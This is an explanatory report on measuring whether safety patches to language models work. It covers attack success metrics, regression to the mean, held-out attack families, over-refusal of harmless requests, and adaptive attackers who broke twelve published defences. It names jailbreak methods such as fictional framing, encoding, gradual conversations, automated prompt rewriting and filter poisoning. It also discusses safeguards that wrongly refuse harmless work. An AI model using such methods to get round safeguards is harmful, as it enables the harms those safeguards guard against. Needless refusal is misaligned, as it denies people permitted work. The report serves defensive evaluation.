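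The model applies to an attacker who makes independent attempts and learns nothing from them, so it does not describe the attackers in the section "Testing against attackers who adapt to the patch". It also implies that every request breaks eventually. If a filter blocks some requests without exception, ASR@N levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues handle this case by assuming that a share π of requests can never be broken and multiplying the predicted rate by 1 − π. With few attempts per request, though, it is hard to tell unbreakable requests from those that break once in several thousand tries.

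When the budget is limited, testing more requests can be better than testing each one more often. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The developer in the running example already has 1,000 prompts, so this would mean sending each prompt ten times to each version of the model.

### A patch that halves one rate and raises another

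Suppose now that the developer has done this and fitted a curve to each version. These numbers are invented, and separate from the fall from 80 failures to 50. Before the patch, the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1.8. After it, they follow one with α = 0.5 and β = 9.5. The averages are 0.2/2 = 10% and 0.5/10 = 5%, so the patch has halved ASR@1. The formula above gives the rest:

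| Attempts per request | ASR before the patch | ASR after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| 1,000 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

From the sixteenth attempt onwards, the patched model is the easier one to break.

Before the patch, about 5% of requests succeeded more than half the time, and these produced about a third of all single-attempt failures. After the patch, only about one request in 3,000 succeeded that often. This drop lowered the average sharply, but a persistent attacker would have broken the original 5% anyway, so fixing them hardly affects ASR@1000.

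At the other end, 29% of requests had less than a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt before the patch, and only 11% do after it. Many requests that the old model almost never answered now succeed occasionally. This barely changes the success rate for a single attempt, but it greatly raises the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. Retraining might have this effect if it taught the model to refuse the most obvious attacks but made its other refusals slightly less consistent.

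Whether this patch is an improvement depends on the attacker. It helps someone who wants the answer to one particular request and can automate 1,000 attempts, but hinders someone who tries a different harmful request each time and would be happy with any success. Feng and colleagues show that only the average failure rate matters for the second attacker. The patch lowers this attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 65% (1 − 0.9^10) to 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

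The result also depends on whether some requests never break. If the patch made a fifth of all requests unbreakable and the rest followed the second curve, ASR@1000 after the patch would be about 72%, just below the original 73%. A developer who cares about attackers with 1,000 attempts would need to check the extrapolation by running at least some requests 1,000 times.

### Any attempt, every attempt and other rules

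ASR@N counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations find a harmful result. They argue that a prompt that works once in ten attempts should not count the same as one that works every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which shrinks as k grows, while the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with N.

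The stricter rule reverses the conclusion about the invented patch. The share of requests on which two attempts both succeed falls from 4.0% to 0.7%, because the patch fixed nearly all the requests that failed reliably. This rule is appropriate when an attacker needs a dependable method, for example to sell a jailbreak to others. It would miss most of the risk when a single harmful answer is enough to do the damage, as with instructions for a weapon.

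Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models. Evaluating ten times instead of once lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they compared. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another, fell from 96% to 80%. But the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. Their figures are therefore better evidence of an inconsistent judge than of jailbreaks that work only sometimes.

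Other rules apply when testers have several attack methods. Suppose three methods each succeed on a different third of the requests. The success rate is 100% if success by any method counts, but only 33% if testers count just the best single method. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the label "Top-1" for both rules. They also distinguish attacks scored on the requests used to develop them from attacks scored on new requests, since attacks will usually look stronger on the requests they were developed on.

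| Rule | A request counts as broken if | Suits an attacker who |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | one attempt succeeds | tries once and gives up |
| Any of N attempts | at least one attempt succeeds | can retry cheaply |
| Any of several methods | at least one method succeeds | knows all the methods |
| Best single method | the method with the highest overall rate succeeds | wants one reusable attack |
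| Every one of k attempts | all attempts succeed | needs a dependable attack |

Adding methods or attempts generally raises the rates that count any success, so a report has to give the number along with the rule.

### One message or a whole conversation

Attackers can also respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or leading up to it gradually. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), of the technology company Cisco, compared 15 proprietary models under single messages and under conversations in which the attacker could adapt. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 conversational attacks across all the models. Six of the results are:

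| Model | Single-message ASR | Conversation ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed about 12 times as often as GPT-5.4 on single messages, but less than a third as often in conversations, where it had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models. A company choosing between these two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which failure rate it compared.

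Comparing models within a column is fairly sound, because Cisco used the same testing software and the same banks of prompts for every model. Comparing the two columns for a single model is much weaker. An attacker who may send several messages can begin with the best single message, so on identical requests, with one verdict per request, longer conversations should not lower the attacker's success rate. Yet the rate fell by 26 to 35 percentage points for all three Nova models, so the columns must differ in more than the number of messages. They also count different things. The single-message rate is a share of prompts, while the conversation rate is a share of attacks, with nearly five attacks per conversation on average. By the first condition of Chouldechova and colleagues, the gap between the columns therefore cannot be read as the effect of conversation alone, though Conley and Chang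 treat it as their most important finding and recommend a manual review of any model where it exceeds 15 points.

An average over many conversational attacks can also mislead. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments and counted the transfers that broke the rules. Attacks with forged receipts produced one such transfer in 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 in 2,183 conversational ones. In the other categories it compares, conversation made little difference. A patch that made the agent reject forged receipts would therefore remove most of the danger that long conversations seemed to add in that test, but it might not help a chatbot resist gradual persuasion.

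The two Grok rows show the effect of the model's settings. In conversations, the failure rate was 88% with reasoning off and 43% with reasoning on, a setting that has the model work through a problem before it answers. A developer who tested the old version with reasoning off and the patched version with it on could mistake that difference for the effect of the patch.

### Writing the target down before patching

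With so many possible rates, a developer who chooses one after seeing the results can usually find one that improved. It is safer to write the target quantity down before building the patch. For the running example, it might read:

> The failure rate is the share of harmful requests for which a user without access to the model's weights gets at least one answer that breaks the safety rules within 100 independent single-message attempts. The requests are sampled from those sent to the public chatbot in the past three months, in proportion to how often they occur. The attempts use the system prompt, filters and temperature that customers receive.

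The safety rules need their own written definition, with examples of borderline answers, so that two careful people would usually agree on a verdict. The developer should also read the test requests and remove any that the model would be right to answer.

The number of attempts should reflect how many attackers can make. If the service suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests and new accounts are hard to get, ASR@20 may be more realistic than ASR@1000. If attackers can download the model and run it themselves, this limit doesn't apply. The choice of rate should also depend on how serious the harm is. For insults, the developer may care mostly about how often ordinary users see them, which the single-attempt rate in live traffic measures. For a request where one complete answer could help someone kill many people, the rate over many attempts is the better target.

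It also helps to store the outcome of every attempt separately, along with the prompt, the model settings and the full response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. They also found that faulty comparisons often can't be corrected later without detailed records. With ten recorded attempts per request, the developer can calculate ASR@1, ASR@10 or the share of requests that failed every time, and fit a curve to estimate ASR@100.

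Many developers will want to track more than one rate, such as ASR@1 for ordinary users and ASR@100 for determined attackers. They should decide in advance which rate will determine whether they release the patch if the two lead to different conclusions. The hypothetical patch above lowers ASR@1 from 10% to 5% but raises ASR@100 from 57% to 71%, so a team that had chosen ASR@100 would not release it.

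## Choosing test cases: known failures, close variants and harmless requests

The developer has settled on a target failure rate and now needs cases to measure it with. A test that contains only past failures will often show an improvement even if the patch does nothing. This is a problem with testing only the 80 prompts that failed before the patch, although they are the failures it should repair and take less work to test than 1,000 prompts.

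### Why past failures seem to disappear

Suppose each of 1,000 prompts fails 10% of the time. In a first run, about 100 fail. The developer changes nothing and reruns only those 100. Each still has a 10% chance of failing, so about 10 fail and 90 pass, as if 90% of the failures had been fixed. If the developer had rerun all 1,000 prompts, about 90 of those that passed the first time would have failed, and the total would have stayed near 100.

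Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When we pick out the extreme results of a noisy measurement and measure the same cases again, they tend to come out closer to the average, because luck helped to make them extreme. How large the effect is depends on how the failure probabilities vary between prompts. A prompt with failure probability q gets into the rerun with probability q and then fails again with probability q. If E stands for the average over all prompts, the share of first-run failures that fail again is therefore

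E[q²] / E[q].

The 80 failures in the running example could come from very different sets of prompts:

| Failure probabilities without a patch | Failures in the first run | Failures when those 80 are rerun | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts fail 8% of the time | 80 | about 6 | 92% |
| 160 prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 80 | about 40 | 50% |
| 80 prompts fail every time, the rest never | 80 | 80 | 0% |

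If failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the share of failures that recur on a rerun is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). The hypothetical unpatched model in the previous section had α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, so 40% of its failures would recur and the other 60% would look repaired.

Health insurers face the same problem when they evaluate programmes for their costliest patients. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives figures for health plan members with any of three chronic illnesses over two years when no programme for those illnesses was running. The costliest fifth of patients with each illness averaged roughly $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. A programme for high-cost patients that began between the two years would have seemed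 to cut their costs by at least half. Linden adds that companies selling such programmes have long argued for evaluating them without a control group, which works in their favour.

AI researchers can make this mistake too. Coding agents can load "skills", folders of written instructions for particular tasks, and the SkillsBench benchmark measures how much these help. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) examined a rule that used an agent's score without a skill to decide whether to load the skill. In the benchmark's logs, the rule seemed to raise scores by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they shuffled the labels that recorded which runs had used a skill, which removed any real effect of the skills, the rule still seemed to raise scores by 4 to 7 points. The rule had been scored on the same runs that were used for its decisions, so lucky runs made it look better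 than it was. On runs not used for the decisions, the improvement was not statistically significant.

Testing only the prompts that passed before a patch has the opposite bias, because their scores can't improve. In 259 of Zhang and Long's combinations of agent and task, the agent passed every run without the skill. Adding the skill lowered the score in 66 of them.

### Getting a fair baseline

The simplest remedy is to rerun the old version alongside the new one. Suppose a patch halves every prompt's failure probability from 10% to 5%. On the 100 prompts that failed in the first run, the old version will now fail about 10 times and the patched version about 5. Comparing these two counts correctly shows that failures halved, while comparing the patched version with the first run would suggest a 95% reduction. The baseline must exclude the original 100 failures because the prompts were chosen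 for having failed.

Testing a patch only on past failures cannot show whether it causes new ones. *GRASP* (2026) describes a system that helps AI agents improve their own skills and tests each proposed change on a balanced mix of cases that previously failed and cases that previously passed. The system also reruns the current version on all of these cases, because the stored results may come from an older version. It accepts a change only if the change fixes more cases than it breaks and the number it breaks stays within a fixed limit.

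Results from a balanced mix need reweighting before they can be used to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose the developer tests 50 of the 80 prompts that failed and 50 of the 920 that passed, and finds ten repairs and one new failure. Each failing prompt in the sample represents 1.6 prompts in the full set, while each passing prompt represents 18.4. The best estimate is 16 repairs and about 18 new failures, which would make the patch slightly harmful. That estimate is very rough because it relies on only one new failure, but it shows that ten repairs and one new failure in the sample do not necessarily mean the patch reduced failures overall.

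When the old version is no longer available, or the failures came from live attacks that nobody can repeat, a comparison with systems that did not change can help. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) draws on a game in which players attack one another's AI defences with prompt injections. When defenders changed a defence after an attack had succeeded, the success rate of later attacks from the same family fell from 52% to 22%. Against other players, the same families succeeded 25% of the time before the change and 26% after it, so the attacks had not become less effective in general. Regression to the mean may still explain part of the fall, because the researchers chose these defenders for having just lost and did not choose the other players that way. A comparison group corrects for this effect only if it was selected in the same way.

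Fresh cases avoid the problem altogether because they weren't selected using earlier results. The developer takes a new sample from the source named in the target quantity, such as the past three months of traffic, and runs both versions on it. The drawback is that finding enough failures takes a large sample. At a failure rate of 5%, 1,000 fresh prompts produce only about 50 failures.

Repeating each prompt also helps in choosing and testing cases. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, only about 9 in 1,000 will fail at least three times out of five. A developer who saw so few repeated failures would realise that there was hardly any fixed set of bad prompts to repair. The number of repeats needed depends on the temperature. With the small Llama model that Larsen tested, three responses matched the verdict from repeated sampling more than 97% of the time at low temperatures but only about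 95% at higher ones. Three responses are therefore usually enough to find a model's typical answer to a prompt but not to find rare failures. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time.

### Keeping test cases out of the patch

Developers usually build a patch from the failures they have found, by training the model on them or by writing a filter that catches them. If they test the patch on the same prompts, the test is contaminated. In the running example, a patch that only taught the model to recognise 30 of the 80 failing prompts would lower the measured rate from 8% to 5%, while the rate on new prompts stayed at 8%. Rerunning the old version wouldn't reveal this, because the fall on those 30 prompts is real. To find out whether the patch works on other prompts, developers need held-out cases, which are test cases that nobody used to find, design or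 train the patch.

Test cases are usually chosen by setting aside a random part of the collected failures. This works badly when many of the prompts are similar. Suppose 40 of 80 failures wrap a harmful request in the same fictional scene. A random split puts about 20 of them in the training half and 20 in the test half, and a patch that detects the scene will do well on both groups. It is safer to hold out a whole attack family, meaning all the prompts that use one method, and train on the rest.

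In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a random split can exaggerate a detector's performance. He trained detectors of malicious prompts on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector reading the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits but 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, random splits overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

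Part of the reason is that many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector could score well by recognising a dataset's style. A separate classifier that Fomin trained identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But the gap was also large among datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, and several standard techniques for making detectors generalise did not close it.

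A detector can still perform well on unfamiliar attacks. The one in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) looks for attempts to extract a system prompt. When its developers left out one of four attack families at a time, it caught on average 99.98% of attacks from the missing family and flagged no harmless prompts. However, all four families have the same goal, so generalising across them is easier than generalising across jailbreaks as a whole. The developers also split the harmless prompts at random, so the detector may have done well partly by recognising their sources.

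*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a protocol that keeps every example of a jailbreak type in either the training data or the test data, but its designers could apply it only to types with enough examples. Deciding what counts as one family also takes judgement. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in two attack families, even the best single configuration missed prompts that other configurations of the same attack could break. A developer who patches against one configuration should therefore hold out other configurations of that attack as well as other families. Harmful requests can also leak between the training and test sets. If both sets contain the same request in different disguises, the patched model may have learned to recognise the topic rather than the attack.

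### One example per attack

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind after seeing a handful of examples, since no defence had yet stopped every attack. The paper was an influential early test of how far a patch based on a few failures generalises. It used six attack strategies, such as leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic or writing the request in code. For each strategy, the researchers built a training set, a test set of the same attack and a test set of a modified version. Each set had its own 100 harmful requests, so a patch could not succeed by memorising requests.

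The patches all relied on what Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model is given one successful jailbreak and writes up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The most effective patch used these imitations and harmless prompts to retrain a filter that screens a user's input. After one example of each strategy, this patch cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the familiar attacks and more than 15 on the modified ones. These are averages over three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

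Another patch, which had a model write text-matching rules, also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but lost much more of its benefit on the modified ones. Testing only familiar attacks would have understated the difference between the two patches. Attackers' average success rate against the retrained filter, over both kinds of test, fell from 12% without the imitations to about 1.3% with the full 1,000.

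Even the modified attacks were variants of attacks the filter had been exposed to, such as the same trick with a different code. We therefore can't infer from the 15-fold drop how the filter would handle a new strategy.

All five patches also made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for the retrained filter, but this test was less strict than the one for attacks, because Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and also took the harmless training prompts from it. They acknowledge that this overlap may partly explain why the increase was small. Harmless test cases therefore need to be held out from training as carefully as harmful ones.

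*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined how long such a filter lasts, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% when the detector was set to flag one harmless request in 1,000. Splitting cases by date is a good test for a patch because everything after the cut-off is as unfamiliar as real new attacks were at the time. However, the people who wrote these jailbreaks weren't trying to get past this detector, and Piet and colleagues warn that retraining on its own verdicts fails against completely novel attacks.

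Attackers can also exploit a filter that learns from observed attacks. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that planted examples can make a filter retrained by the Rapid Response method refuse 98% of harmless questions about professional law.

### Testing the neighbourhood of each failure

A test of a specific repair can cover the prompts around each failure in more detail. The most detailed attempt so far is *PatchBench*, an October 2026 benchmark by Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (unrelated to the software-repair benchmark of the same name mentioned earlier). It starts from failures that the researchers confirmed in particular models, because a patch has nothing to repair if the model already refuses the prompt.

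The researchers collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates and unsuitable items. They sent these to eight open models at temperature 0. An automatic judge, WildGuard, flagged 6,380 answers as harmful. Another model compared pairs of answers to rank them by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept the worst 50. This produced 400 confirmed failures, mostly about weapons, hacking and fraud.

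For each failure, a language model then wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

- 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.
- Five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original.
- Five harmless prompts that reuse its dangerous words, for instance in a factual question.

The benchmark has two scores. The harmful-neighbour correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the patched model refuses. The benign-neighbour preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

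The researchers tested four patches based on activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations to push it towards refusal. AST applies the same push to every prompt. CAST applies it only when the activations resemble those for harmful prompts. AdaSteer varies the strength from prompt to prompt and adds a counteracting push for requests that seem harmless. AlphaSteer learns an adjustment that should shrink to almost nothing on harmless prompts. The researchers also gave each patched model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

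| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.28% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.78% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.47% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.09% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.21% |

AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and AST made the model refuse harmful prompts at similar rates, but AST also made it refuse more than half of the harmless neighbours, about twice as many as AlphaSteer did. A general test is no substitute for testing harmless neighbours. With CAST, the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours that CAST left alone fell by 26.3 points.

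The larger drop can also be on MMLU. On Mistral-7B, AlphaSteer lowered the MMLU score by 10.3 points but the score on harmless neighbours by only 3.4 points, so a developer needs both measures.

Averaged over four small models, AST had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts (90.2%) but let through the smallest share of harmless ones (51.5%). AlphaSteer refused 79.8% of harmful prompts and let through 89.7% of harmless ones. On the much larger Llama-4-Scout, AST let through 94.5% of harmless neighbouring prompts and AlphaSteer only 74.8%, although AlphaSteer also refused more harmful prompts. A patch's results on one model therefore don't reliably predict its results on another.

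The researchers chose each original prompt because the model answered it, yet in the top row of the table, the unpatched model refused 31.2% of the originals and their harmful variants. Rewording a failing prompt often makes the failure go away, even with no randomness in the model's output. The variants therefore need to be run on the unpatched model too. A developer who assumed that they had all failed before the patch would credit the patch with refusals that the old model already gave.

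These scores count only refusals, so a patched model that answered a harmless question with nonsense would not score any worse. WildGuard's labels matched the majority verdict of three people on 92.6% of 202 sampled responses. It missed refusals more often than it reported false ones, which makes the patches look slightly better on harmless prompts than they are. When GPT-4o wrote the neighbours instead of Mistral Large, the share of harmless neighbours that Llama-3.1-8B patched with CAST did not refuse dropped from 70.8% to 60.6%. The order of the four methods stayed the same on average, so the benchmark is better for ranking patches than for measuring an exact rate of damage.

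The researchers had also used separate prompts of the same kinds to build and tune the patches, so the patches might refuse unfamiliar attacks less often than they refused these harmful variants. The damage to harmless prompts is more striking because the tuning took such prompts into account.

In the running example, this method would turn the 80 failures into 1,520 harmful variants and 800 harmless neighbours. The developer would run both versions on all of them and report the results for each group separately.

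### What a patch costs harmless users

Evaluators should count over-refusals separately because harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A patch reduces failures on the harmful requests from 80 to 50, as in the running example, but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests. It prevents 30 failures but causes 9,990 unnecessary refusals, or 333 for each failure prevented. That may be worthwhile if the failures could help someone build a weapon, but it isn't if they are mild insults.

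A developer can't get the 1% in this calculation from close neighbours. They show where a patch does damage, but they are much more likely to trigger it than ordinary requests are. CAST's fall of 26.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B might affect very few users of a recipe service but many users of a chemistry tutor. To estimate the effect on users, a developer needs a random sample of harmless requests from the service itself, and a separate check for any group that relies on words that can trigger the patch, such as nurses or security engineers.

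Developers sometimes knowingly block harmless requests. After someone reported a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its developer, Anthropic, trained an improved filter to block the behaviour described in the report. The company said that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive security work, and that its safeguards deliberately block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. It has also acknowledged that many users complained that the model's safeguards were too broad. Testing only the reported bypass and its variants could show whether such a filter blocks them, but would miss security engineers' legitimate work that the filter also blocks.

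### What known failures are good for

Past failures are still worth keeping, because they are easy to rerun and a failure that persists is strong evidence that the patch did not work. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, by the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct harmful request. But a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged, with a 100% success rate across the areas tested, which included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

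Rerunning one public jailbreak before release would have shown that the new version had not closed this gap, even without a representative sample. Catching the gap before release was especially important because anyone can download the model's weights, and DeepSeek cannot patch copies that other people already have.

A known failure that now passes is much weaker evidence, because it may have passed by chance or because the model learned to recognise that one prompt. Known failures therefore work well as a test that every new version must pass. Each should be run several times and kept separate from the cases used to estimate the failure rate. The test should include attacks on earlier models and on competitors' models, since the DeepSeek jailbreak would not have appeared in a list of V4-Pro's own failures.

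### When a test set wears out

Even a good test set becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic's tests of Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a user's web browser, show this happening over a year. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, reports prompt-injection tests with 123 cases in 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific kinds of attack, new safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. The rate may have fallen much further there than in the broader test because Anthropic had worked on defences against those kinds of attack in particular.

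By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the test first developed for the pilot succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the additional safeguards. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can still reveal that a new version has become worse, but it can no longer show that one has become better or tell two good versions apart. (What zero failures imply about the true rate is a matter for the section "Watching for failures after release and estimating those not yet seen".)

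Anthropic replaced the test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, again without additional safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against the older Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. Opus 5 had seemed invulnerable on the old test only because the attacks were too weak. With the full set of safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, so the new test is already close to saturation for the complete system.

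Without a result for the older Opus 4.5 on the new test, a reader might compare Opus 5's 3.8% with its zero on the old test and conclude that safety had declined. The 17.6% also cannot be compared with the 23.6% from 2025, because the attacks differ and Anthropic had since changed its grading system and turned on extended reasoning. A developer who replaces a test set should run at least one older version of the model on the new set, with the same judge and settings as the new version.

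Training can also make a test less useful. Anthropic adds attacks that succeed against its current models to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards, so those attacks are no longer held-out cases. Anthropic does not say whether any of the retired test's attacks had entered the library, so the zero could reflect general resistance to prompt injection, familiarity with those attacks, or both.

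A test set can become less reliable with use even if no model trains on it, because developers use it to choose between patches. Suppose four candidate patches all have a true failure rate of 5% on each of 200 test prompts. Each should fail about 10 times, but the best of the four will average only about 7 failures. The developer picks that one and reports a rate of 3.5%, although it is no better than the others. This is regression to the mean again, with patches in place of prompts, and economists call it the winner's curse.

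*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines a system that repeats this selection many times. In each round, a model writes four new versions of an instruction, and the system scores them on a test set that it reuses every round. The researchers held out another 600 items and defined the inflation as the gap between the scores on the reused set and on those items. A developer can likewise compare candidate patches on one set of cases and measure the winner on a second, unused set. Once the result on the second set has influenced a decision to change the patch, the next version needs to be measured on new cases.

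## Testing against attackers who adapt to the patch

Held-out cases are new to the patch, but they don't change after a refusal. A person who is refused in live use can try another trick or ask other people what works. Security researchers call someone who changes method in response to a defence an adaptive attacker. A patch that does well on an unchanging set of test cases may do very little against an adaptive attacker.

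### When old attacks stop working

Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts in the running example wrap a harmful request in fiction and the other half write it in code. Before the patch, 30 of the fictional prompts and 50 of the coded ones cause failures. The patch blocks the fictional trick completely and does nothing about the code, so failures drop from 80 to 50. But an attacker who knows both tricks and uses the better one still succeeds 10% of the time, the same as before the patch.

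The security company 0DIN has tested known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which 0DIN lost access to before it had finished testing. The drop is evidence that the later models better resist people who copy known jailbreaks, but it is much weaker evidence about people who invent new ones, because a developer is most likely to have trained against the jailbreaks that are already known.

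*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. Most of the successful attacks revised their prompts over repeated attempts, so a test using only fixed disguises would have missed most of them.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

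The most thorough demonstration of this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences' designers had mostly tested them on fixed sets of known attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that used little computing power and weren't adapted to the defence. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

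Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attacker. One used calculations inside the model, one was a language model that learned from its successes and failures, and one searched through many variations of a prompt. The fourth was a group of over 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best and checked the successes by hand.

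| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
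| Hidden checks that attackers supposedly don't know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | Up to 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

Fixed attacks, by contrast, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human competitor succeeded in each. This doesn't show that a typical competitor was better than the automated search, because the human result combines everyone's attempts.

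The defences can't be ranked by these percentages, because the researchers followed each defence's original test and the tests differed. Some attackers also had help that real ones may lack. Against the filters, for example, the automated search could see how confident the filter was that each prompt was malicious. Even so, the results are strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well a defence will resist someone who sets out to break it.

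### Whether a patch has to stop everyone

Nasr and colleagues made the usual assumption in security research that attackers have plenty of computing power. They tested whether each defence could withstand a strong attack, and did not try to measure how much effort it took to break. A developer therefore can't tell from a 96% success rate whether the attack took an afternoon or a month.

Few users will train a model to attack a chatbot. If most failures in live use come from people who paste in a jailbreak from a forum, a patch that blocks those jailbreaks could prevent most of the harm, even if experts can still get through. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They describe filters as limited but useful, because filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

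There is also a case for making attacks harder when the possible harm is severe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. A draft severity scale from Anthropic rates a jailbreak partly by how hard it is to find and how much work it takes to use.

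The weakness of this argument is that attackers can share what they find. The first person to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable one that works across most requests in a harmful category, may need weeks, but if that person publishes it, everyone else needs only minutes. Increasing the effort needed to find a jailbreak therefore protects people only if working jailbreaks stay private or the developer can block them soon after they spread. A developer who can't rely on either should give more weight to the strongest attackers.

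### Giving both versions an equal attacker

To find out how much a patch helps against adaptive attackers, the developer has to let them adapt to the old version as well as the new one. Suppose red-teamers write one set of attacks while working against the old version and, with the same effort, another set while working against the patched version. The developer then runs both sets on both versions. The top row below is the running example, and the bottom row is also invented:

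| Attacks written against | Success on the old version | Success on the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| The old version | 8% | 5% |
| The patched version | 4% | 8% |

A developer who saw only the top row would conclude that the patch had cut failures by more than a third, while one who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it had doubled them. The fair comparison is between each version's failure rate against attacks written for that version. That rate is 8% for both, so the patch forced attackers to change their methods but did not make them less successful.

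This comparison works only if both sets of attackers have the same time, computing power, number of attempts, feedback on how close they came, and starting knowledge. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, their automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without being told how the defence worked and 95% of the time when told. A red team that knows the old version well and nothing about the patch will make the patch look stronger than it will be once its details leak. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers details of every defence in the system.

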